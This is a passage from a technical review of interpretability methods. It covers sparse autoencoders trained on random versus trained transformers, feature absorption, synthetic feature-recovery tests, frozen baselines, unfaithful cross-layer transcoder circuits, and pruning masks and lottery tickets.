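The fuzzing score was also a poor guide to SAE quality. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained much smaller SAEs, with two latents per dimension and k set to 4. These produced clearly worse reconstructions, but their latents scored about as well as those of the full-sized SAEs.

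One measure did separate the networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p ln p

A latent that responds only to the token "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

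Examples from the largest model fit this pattern. One latent in the trained version responded to words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The latents from the random versions mostly responded to single tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Llama's explanations could make these latents sound more abstract than they were. For one latent whose top three examples all contained "small", the explanation began "Adjectives describing size".

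The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. The control's latents responded to unrelated tokens, and their explanations failed. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and had explanations that worked. An investigator would therefore need to look at both the entropy and the explanation score of each latent, instead of averaging the scores.

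The researchers narrowed their claim between versions. The first version, posted in 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, reported that random and trained transformers give similarly interpretable latents across model sizes and layers. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It limits the result to "many settings" and concludes that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found features the network learned and uses. The entropy results support this claim about the scores better than they support the original title.

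### Why a random network can look sparse

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions from a long list. If the columns of a matrix D are the directions and the vector z holds their strengths, most of them zero, then x = Dz. Now multiply x by any matrix W, random or trained:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Wx is also a sum of directions, the columns of WD, with the same strengths z. For example, if x = 2d₁ + 3d₇, then Wx = 2(Wd₁) + 3(Wd₇), so two directions are active both before and after. A little noise in x doesn't change the argument, since W transforms the noise as well. The new directions may be harder to tell apart, because W can move two of them close together, but the data still has a sparse description after any number of linear steps.

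Text enters a language model in an extremely sparse form. Each position holds one token from the vocabulary, so z has a single nonzero entry and the columns of D are the token embeddings. A random linear network preserves this sparsity, and an SAE trained on its activations could do well by giving each common token its own latent. The noise control has no fixed embeddings to pass on.

Real networks are not linear, so Heap and colleagues turned to a toy model. They generated data from 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small MLP with random weights and a ReLU. They then trained SAEs on the MLP's inputs and outputs, using a range of sparsity penalties. The SAEs trained on the inputs, where the true directions were known, recovered those directions almost perfectly when the penalty was neither too high nor too low.

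The MLP's outputs have no known directions to recover, so the researchers measured how sparse the SAE could be at a given reconstruction quality and compared this with Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. The structured inputs allowed a much sparser description than the Gaussian inputs, but this gap almost closed after the random MLP, which made even the structureless Gaussian data look sparse. When they repeated the test with GloVe word vectors, an older kind of embedding, both the word vectors and the Gaussian data again became easier to describe sparsely after a random MLP.

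A random transformer could therefore look sparse in two ways. It could preserve sparsity already in the text, or its nonlinear layers could create sparsity from any input. In the second case, the sparsity would come from the network's architecture rather than the data or training. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is larger. Their noise control gives some reason to favour the text, since its reconstructions tended to get worse in later layers, whereas the toy model might suggest they would improve. But the control had trained weights, so a network with random weights and noise for embeddings would be a more direct test.

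### How much of the result comes from the scoring

SAE researchers have replied that the similar scores are partly due to the automated pipeline. A latent that fires on a single token is the easiest kind to explain, because "fires on this token" predicts its activations almost perfectly. Suppose single-token latents score 0.95 on average and more abstract ones 0.75. An SAE with equal numbers of each would average 0.85, while an SAE with only single-token latents would average 0.95, even though it had found no abstract features.

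The evidence from Heap and colleagues is consistent with this. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, and this relationship was weaker in the trained network. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version's scores also appeared to fall in the later layers, where its latents were least tied to particular tokens. So the reply is probably right, but it is still a problem to cite a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned, because a random network would get a similar score.

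Other ways of judging latents do separate trained networks from random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a randomized version of their one-layer model. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others fired on apparently arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

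Models trained on board game records allow a stricter test, because researchers know the state of the board at every move and can check whether the latents correspond to it. On this test, SAEs did much better on trained models than on random ones. This makes sense because a piece's position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that responds only to the latest move can't track it.

A different check is to retrain the SAE and see whether the same latents return. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed that sets each SAE's starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring when another SAE had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs.

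This check may not separate trained networks from random ones. If the latents of SAEs on random networks mostly respond to particular tokens, many of them might recur too, since the tokens are the same in every run. But the latents that failed to recur in GPT-2 were somewhat like those Heap and colleagues found in random networks, in that they often responded to surface details of the text. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for explanations of the stable latents, which more often described phrases.

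Many latents also fail to recur in trained networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of them. A latent's failure to recur is therefore weak evidence that it came from the data alone.

### Features of the data and features of the model

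Even if the features that SAEs find scored perfectly for interpretability, they might not be the ones the model uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods like SAEs are likely to find features of the activations and miss features of the model, which are those its own computations use. Activations are transformed data, so they contain many patterns from the data that the network never uses.

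Suppose a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and every data point lies on one complicated curve. The network hasn't learned this and treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE trained on its activations might still find latents for different segments of the curve. These latents would describe the activations sparsely and accurately, even though the network doesn't use the relationship between x and y.

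A network's own calculations can also produce structure that it doesn't use. In another of the essay's examples, ten neurons together approximate x², but the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations, so the other nine directions are by-products. An investigator can't tell from the activations alone which direction the next layer uses, and can find it only by looking at the neurons' outgoing weights.

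Random networks are the extreme case of this argument. They have no learned features, so anything an SAE finds in them must be a feature of the activations. Heap and colleagues found such features, which scored well on automated measures. This doesn't establish that the latents in a trained network are of the same kind, and the differences in entropy suggest that many are not.

Some defenders of SAEs reply that a decomposition needn't match the model's own to be useful. If an SAE returns "red square" as one latent where the model uses separate directions for colour and shape, the investigator still learns that the model represents both. This is a good answer when the SAE has divided the model's features differently, but it doesn't help with the curve, where the latents describe something the model doesn't use. To rule out latents of that kind, investigators have to look at what the network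 does with its activations.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, look for sparsity in the connections between latents. They train two top-k SAEs at once, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y. They can then rewrite the MLP as a function from input latents to output latents, which decodes the input latents, runs the MLP, and encodes the result. Entry Jᵢⱼ of this function's Jacobian J is the rate at which output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly. If most entries are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

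Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + ‖y − y′‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where x′ and y′ are the two reconstructions. The last term is a sparsity prior on the connections. With λ at zero, it disappears and the result is two ordinary SAEs. A full Jacobian would have around a billion entries for every token, but with k set to 32, only 32 latents are active on each side and at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can differ from zero. Training a pair on the smallest Pythia took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

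In one example from the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an input latent was strongly connected to an output latent, and both fired on the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" and "couldn". The penalty made the Jacobian much sparser and reconstruction slightly worse, while the latents' automated scores stayed about the same.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so an entry near zero does not rule out a large effect from a larger change. Farnik and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs of latents. The relationship was a straight line for 88% of pairs, flat up to a threshold and then straight for another 10%, and neither for 2%. In the 410-million-parameter model, they also subtracted 1 from the input latents, whose values were typically about 2.5. The slope correctly predicted the size of the change in the output for 97.7% of pairs. The entries are therefore a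 good guide to how the latents affect one another within this layer.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with random weights. In layers from two Pythia models, a smaller proportion of the Jacobian's entries exceeded each threshold in the trained network than in the random one. The difference was modest but present even with ordinary SAEs. Adding the penalty reduced the number of large entries in both networks, but by more in the trained one. The penalty can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both. Random networks may have latents that score as well as a trained network's, but on this evidence they are not connected as sparsely.

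However, counting the entries above a fixed threshold makes a Jacobian look sparser if all its entries shrink. Suppose three entries are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. All of them exceed 0.01, but if training made the MLP's outputs five times smaller, none would. The participation ratio would be about 2.5 in both cases, because it depends only on the entries' relative sizes.

Farnik and colleagues considered this objection when they compared Jacobians with and without the penalty. Measures that depend mainly on the largest entries stayed roughly steady while those that depend on all entries fell, so the penalty mostly concentrated the Jacobians in fewer entries rather than shrinking them overall. This check did not cover the difference between trained and random networks, part of which could still be a difference in size. The experiments were also limited to single MLP layers of an older design, while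 most recent language models use MLPs that multiply two quantities for each neuron.

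## Testing sparse dictionaries where the true features are known

Training an SAE on a randomized network shows what it finds when there are no learned features. In the opposite test, researchers build artificial activations from features they have chosen, train an SAE on them, and see how many of those features it recovers. This test isn't possible on a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Artificial data therefore gives the clearest evidence on whether a sparsity penalty leads an SAE to learn the true features or others that merely satisfy the penalty.

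### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can favour one diagonal latent over two true features that occur together. This does particular harm when one of the features never occurs without the other. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so "dog" never occurs without "animal". An SAE with two latents could learn the two true directions. Or it could keep "animal" and replace "dog" with a merged latent of length one that points halfway between them. The penalties, in units of λ, would be as follows:

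| Dictionary | Text about a cat | Text about a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| "Animal" and the merged latent | 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the wrong one uses fewer active latents, so the training objective favours it. In that dictionary, the "animal" latent does not activate on texts about dogs. An investigator who read the texts that activate it would see cats, horses and birds, and would have little reason to suspect that dogs were missing. A hard limit on the number of active latents creates the same incentive, because a latent that merges "animal" and "dog" counts as one instead of two.

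Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) called this failure "feature absorption" in *A Is for Absorption*. They found latents that seemed to fire on every word with a given first letter but skipped some, because more specific latents fired on those words instead.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured a similar case in SAEs trained on the output of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs beginning with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as", so it looked like a latent for the letter "a". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, its counterpart still fired on all the "ah" inputs, but on only 24% of those with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". Those three prefixes now had their own latents, each pointing partly in the "a" direction.

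Absorption allows exact reconstruction only when the general feature is at least as strong as the specific one. If "animal" has strength A and "dog" has strength D, the merged dictionary has to give the "animal" latent a strength of A − D, and an SAE's activations can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume in their theory that specific features are sometimes stronger than the general ones above them, which rules out exact absorption. But a trained SAE can have some reconstruction error, so it may still absorb a feature if the specific feature is rarely the stronger one.

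### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a larger test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, the frequencies were heavy-tailed, ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, because real SAE latents also vary greatly in how often they fire. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

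They compared the top-k SAE with three other designs. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so some inputs get more than 20 latents and others fewer. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE, here built on BatchTopK, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

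| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, heavy-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU still reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 67% of the variance in the equal-frequency data, where each recovered only three of the 3,200 features, and 71% in the heavy-tailed data. Someone who saw only the reconstruction scores would not have known that the dictionaries were wrong.

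Recovering only 9% of the features in the heavy-tailed case is less bad than it sounds, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The missing features would matter much less to someone describing typical inputs than to someone looking for something rare.

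All four designs have a sparsity prior set to the correct level, yet the top-k design found nearly all the features when they were equally common. So the prior alone can't explain the failures, and the way each design selects its active latents must matter too. Korznikov and colleagues suggest the simpler top-k mechanism may be more stable on artificial data, but they doubt its success carries over to language models.

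The test also has unusually many active features for its 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. If an encoder measures each feature by its overlap with the activation, a feature of strength 1 gives a reading of about 1, but the 20 active features together give each absent feature a random reading with a spread of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then read higher than 1. The same calculation for Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 of 73,728 features active, gives a spread of 0.26 and only about five false readings above 1. Real activations may therefore be easier in this respect, but they are probably harder in another, because real features are correlated and Korznikov and colleagues made theirs independent.

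The researchers later ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. Top-k again did best, and the results show that two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well while one matches the true features much more closely. With k set to 20, top-k explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64. BatchTopK needed a target of 100 to explain 89%, and its average similarity was only 0.49.

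### Setting the wrong number of active latents

Korznikov and colleagues knew how many features were active in their data, so they could set their SAEs to use the same number of active latents. With a real model, investigators have to guess that number. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE learns incorrect features when the guess is wrong. An SAE allowed too few active latents mixes features that tend to occur together, and one allowed too many finds other solutions that also mix them. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs allow too few.

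A small example shows why an SAE mixes features when too few latents can be active. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each with a strength of 1. A third of inputs contain only the first, a third only the second, and a third both. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If its latents match the true directions, it rebuilds single features perfectly but misses one feature when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.33. Tilting the first latent 32 degrees toward the second feature raises the error from 0 to 0.28 when the first feature is alone, but lowers it from 1 to 0.10 when both are present. The average falls to 0.13, so training favours the tilted latent even though no true feature points that way. If the SAE could use both latents at once, the true directions would give no error, and tilting could only add some.

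Peng and colleagues observed something similar with their letter prefixes. As they made the SAE larger, its best latent for the letter "a" first became less accurate and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. They suggest that allowing too few active latents may be the main reason general features appear to break up into specific ones.

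Reconstruction can't identify the right limit on active latents, because raising the limit normally improves reconstruction whether or not the latents are real. This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction against the number of active latents and preferring the design that does better at each level. A dictionary of tilted latents can reconstruct better than the true dictionary with the same number of active latents.

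Each type of SAE also makes assumptions about the shape of concepts, which Hindupur and colleagues (2025) examined in *Projecting Assumptions*. In a standard SAE, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so everything that activates it lies on one side of a flat boundary. No single latent can therefore pick out a concept surrounded on all sides by others. In a top-k SAE without separate thresholds, doubling an activation vector doubles every latent's score without changing their order. The SAE selects the same latents for both vectors, so it can't use different latents for two concepts that differ only in the length of their vectors. It also selects the same number of latents for every input, although one concept may need a single direction and another several. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs failed to recover concepts that broke these assumptions,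 and that changing the type of SAE could reveal some concepts and hide others.

### Whether activations are sparse at all

All these tests assume that an activation is a sum of a few features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to check this directly. They fitted a sparse dictionary to a set of activations, then divided the total strength of the active entries by the strength of the largest one. If three entries have a strength of 2 and the rest are zero, the result is 3, the number of active features. A second version added a penalty for whatever the dictionary did not reconstruct.

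On artificial data, both measures followed the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They were also better than a plain count of nonzero entries at separating data with a sparse structure from several kinds without one. They may fail when there are far more features than dimensions, because the sum then starts to look like Gaussian noise.

Deng and colleagues applied the penalized measure to the token embeddings of several small language models. The embeddings all scored much lower than a Gaussian control, meaning they were sparser. In four small BERT models, every layer appeared sparse, with sparsity highest in the embeddings, lower in the middle layers and higher again in the last layers.

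The result for the embeddings is more convincing because developers usually initialize token embeddings with random Gaussian numbers. The Gaussian control therefore resembles an untrained model, and the difference is probably due to training. In later layers, the architecture could be responsible, since Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP makes even Gaussian data easier to describe sparsely. In either case, a low score shows only that some sparse description exists, not that an SAE has found the right one.

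### Frozen baselines on real activations

Where the true features are unknown, an SAE can still compete against a deliberately handicapped copy of itself. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents of which about 160 were active at a time, and compared them with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value and trains only the encoder.
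- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, so that chance largely decides which inputs activate a latent, and trains the decoder and the thresholds.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start.

The researchers used four kinds of score. The first two were explained variance and an automated interpretability score much like the one in Heap and colleagues' experiments. The third, sparse probing, tested whether a classifier could recognize a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the best one or five latents. For the fourth, causal editing, they transferred latent values from one city's name to another's and checked whether, for example, the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts unchanged.

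The BatchTopK SAE and its baselines scored as follows, with purely random starting directions:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

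The soft-frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) had an average interpretability score of 0.88, and the trained one had 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues argued from such results that an SAE can do well on the usual tests without learning meaningful features.

The soft-frozen decoder doesn't support that argument well, because it is not random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of 0.8 along that direction and a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it. Training can set the direction of the second component freely. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a learned overlap of 0.6 with a real feature would be very large. The learned components also add up when several latents share them. If 16 active latents each contribute 0.6 in the same direction, they total 9.6, while their random components partly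 cancel and combine to only about 0.8 × √16 = 3.2.

The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but a latent can still contain a substantial share of one. They chose the 0.8 limit because the directions in an ordinary SAE had moved little by the time reconstruction levelled off. But they report this for the first 10% of training, which leaves open how far the directions move afterwards.

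The strictly frozen versions are a fairer test, and they did worse. They fell furthest behind the trained SAEs in reconstruction, but the gap in editing is also larger than the table suggests, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 for leaving everything else alone. One failed baseline in the Llama 3 experiments, for example, explained no variance and still scored 0.485. Counting only the score above 0.5, the frozen decoder kept 28% of the trained SAE's editing performance in Gemma, and the frozen encoder kept 64%. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn little from the similar scores there.

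Single-latent probing gives the strongest evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' view. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.702, and its fully trained version scored 0.704. They point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is likely to contain one that happens to correlate with almost any concept. These are good reasons to distrust single-latent probing as a sign that an SAE has found real features. The trained SAE's advantage grew when the classifier could use five latents.

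Interpretability also depends on which half of the SAE is frozen. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and both frozen-decoder versions have a fully trained encoder, so their latents can respond to meaningful inputs even if their output directions are poor. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Learning seems to contribute a good deal to interpretability, mainly through the encoder.

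No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, though this isn't clear from the abstract. The abstract reports baseline scores of 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, all close to the trained SAE's. But the probing score comes from a frozen decoder whose random directions follow the statistical spread of real activations, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

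Korznikov and colleagues softened their claims over time. In the February 2026 version, they wrote that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 abstract, they limited the first claim to three of the four designs and concluded that strong reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the features. In a later version, they recommended that anyone proposing a new SAE also train all three baselines and consider the gap on each measure separately, instead of looking for a single pass or fail.

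The measures may be too unreliable to settle small differences. The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks, which Chanin audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin checked how much each score varies when the same SAE is evaluated again with a new random seed, whether the score agrees with the truth on artificial data, and whether it distinguishes SAEs from different stages of training. Two measures, which test the effect of removing latents tied to a concept or to a misleading correlation, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Even the most reliable, a version of sparse probing, was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. When a baseline matches a trained SAE on such a test, the test may be too weak to detect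 a difference.

### Testing whether a feature is real

If an SAE had found the network's own features, we would expect a second SAE to find them too. Paulo and Belrose measured an overlap of only 30% between two large SAEs with different seeds, which counts against treating a full dictionary as a list of true features. Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are true either. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the merged latent has the lower loss every time, so many runs could agree on the same wrong answer.

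Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for why some latents are stable and others are not. They assume a fixed set of true features exists and prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with a suitable limit on active latents recovers the most common features first. The SAE is sure to recover a feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features too rare to fit in the dictionary. Latents for common features should then persist as the SAE grows, while the remaining latents may vary.

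The tests used two embedding models and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and has no sparsity prior, the overlap was at most 15% and usually near zero.

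This is good evidence that SAEs converge on something stable, at least for common features. It is weaker evidence that the embedding models learned those features, since regularities in the text could also persist across sizes and datasets. Running the same tests on a randomized embedding model would help separate the two explanations.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on one text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced this rate from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare latents. Changing the dictionary size had little effect on the rate.

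The cutoff causes this, because a latent that only just makes the top k can lose its place after a small change in its score or a competitor's. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. So although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that most SAEs allow too few active latents, allowing more can make rare latents less dependable. But a latent that drops out under paraphrase isn't necessarily spurious, because some features concern the exact wording.

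Neither kind of stability shows that the model uses a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observing activations and outputs generally can't establish this. If the activations don't vary along some direction across an investigator's prompts, one could change how the model responds to that direction without altering its output on any of them, so the observations are compatible with any effect. This problem arises in practice. With eleven prompts, the differences between activations span at most ten dimensions, and a typical intervention on a latent lies almost entirely outside them.

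Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues recommend ranking latents by the gradient of the output instead, much as attribution methods do for circuits. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where it had an effect. Correlations predicted this correctly in only 17–35% of those cases. Their accuracy was below 50% probably in part because they used only the last token's activations, and so predicted no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens.

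### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A sparse dictionary can reproduce every activation and still misrepresent how the network computes them. The risk is greatest for transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, with a sparse set of latents in between. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a substitute network whose circuits are easier to read. Researchers then assume that the original network works the same way.

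A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one layer. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that can also write directly to all later layers. This makes circuits smaller because the same feature isn't counted again at each layer it passes through. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this can also remove real intermediate steps.

The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

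e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. One of e and f is therefore 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It equals 1 only when both pairs differ. The network thus works in two steps, and cutting the connection between its layers breaks it.

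With enough pressure toward sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that were equal. Its circuit ran straight from the inputs to the answer and did not show that the second layer used the results of the first. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but its second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

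The sparsity penalty explains the difference. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty. Some cross-layer transcoders join a latent's outputs to all layers into one long vector and penalize that vector's length. A latent that writes with length 1 to each of two layers then has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents would have a total penalty of 2. The same numbers appear in feature absorption, and merging again gives the lower penalty. Over nine layers, the penalty would be 3 for one merged latent and 9 for separate latents.

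In a longer online write-up, the researchers looked for the same pattern in language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the attribution in cross-layer circuits came from the first two layers, but in per-layer circuits it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

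The two methods can also explain the same behaviour differently. When Gemma continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell", the per-layer circuit includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model prefer "selling". The researchers found no similar latents in the cross-layer circuit, which looked like pure memorization. The true circuit is unknown, so they can't be sure which explanation is right, but the effect of suppressing the latents suggests that the cross-layer circuit left out something the model uses.

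The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table can be unusually small. A language model faces far too many inputs to store them all, so a transcoder may have to keep more of the intermediate steps. The researchers propose applying the sparsity penalty separately for each layer a latent writes to, which would remove the advantage of writing to several layers at once. A reader who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers. For now, the most direct check is to cut the connection between the layers in the original network. If the behaviour fails, the circuit needs an intermediate step, even if the sparser version reproduces the output well.

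## Checking whether pruning found the circuit or built it

Pruning methods avoid one problem with transcoders because they only choose among the network's own parts. But removing parts can also change what the network computes. Suppose a neuron receives the same input x through three connections with weights 3, −2 and −1, so that its total is always zero. If a pruning method removes the third connection, the total becomes 3x − 2x = x, and the neuron now passes on an input that it used to cancel.

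Choosing a mask is a form of training. Ordinary training adjusts each weight by small amounts, while masking either leaves a weight alone or sets it to zero, but gradient descent can guide both. If a learned mask leaves a small network that does the task, that network may be a circuit the model already used, or the search may have built it out of the model's parts. Most of the evidence that a search can build a new circuit comes from image classifiers, where researchers first studied masks for a different reason.

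### The lottery ticket hypothesis

By 2018, researchers could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but networks that sparse usually learned poorly when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

1. Give the network random weights and train it.
2. Prune the weights that ended up smallest, by fixing them at zero.
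3. Rewind the remaining weights to the random values they started with.
4. Retrain the smaller network from there.

They usually repeated the cycle, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time, which leaves about 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. One of their networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, it still performed about as well as the full network. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

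As a control, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. The accuracy of these networks began to fall behind the full network's when 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets, which kept their original starting weights. The mask therefore worked best with the starting weights it was found with, so the pattern of connections alone does not explain the winning tickets' accuracy.

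Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork. If so, the sparse subnetwork would be there from the start and pruning would only uncover it. They said this conjecture was untested, and their procedure can't settle it, because it chooses the mask using the trained weights and so brings information from the end of training back to the beginning.

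### Masks that work on untrained weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that "masking is training". Pruning the weights that are smallest after training tends to remove those that shrank during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the direction training was already taking them. Networks generally did worse when the researchers froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero. When the researchers zeroed only the pruned weights that had shrunk and froze the others at their initial values, the networks did as well as or better than those with all pruned weights set to zero.

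If that is right, a mask alone should improve a network with untrained weights. They tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 results below are for their deepest network.

| Weights and mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no mask | about 10% | about 10% |
| Random weights, mask chosen by a simple rule after a training run | 79.3% | 24.0% |
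| The same rule, with each weight replaced by a constant of the same sign | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Random weights, mask learned by gradient descent | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Constants with random signs, learned mask and rescaling | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Trained weights, no mask | 97.7% | 78.3% |

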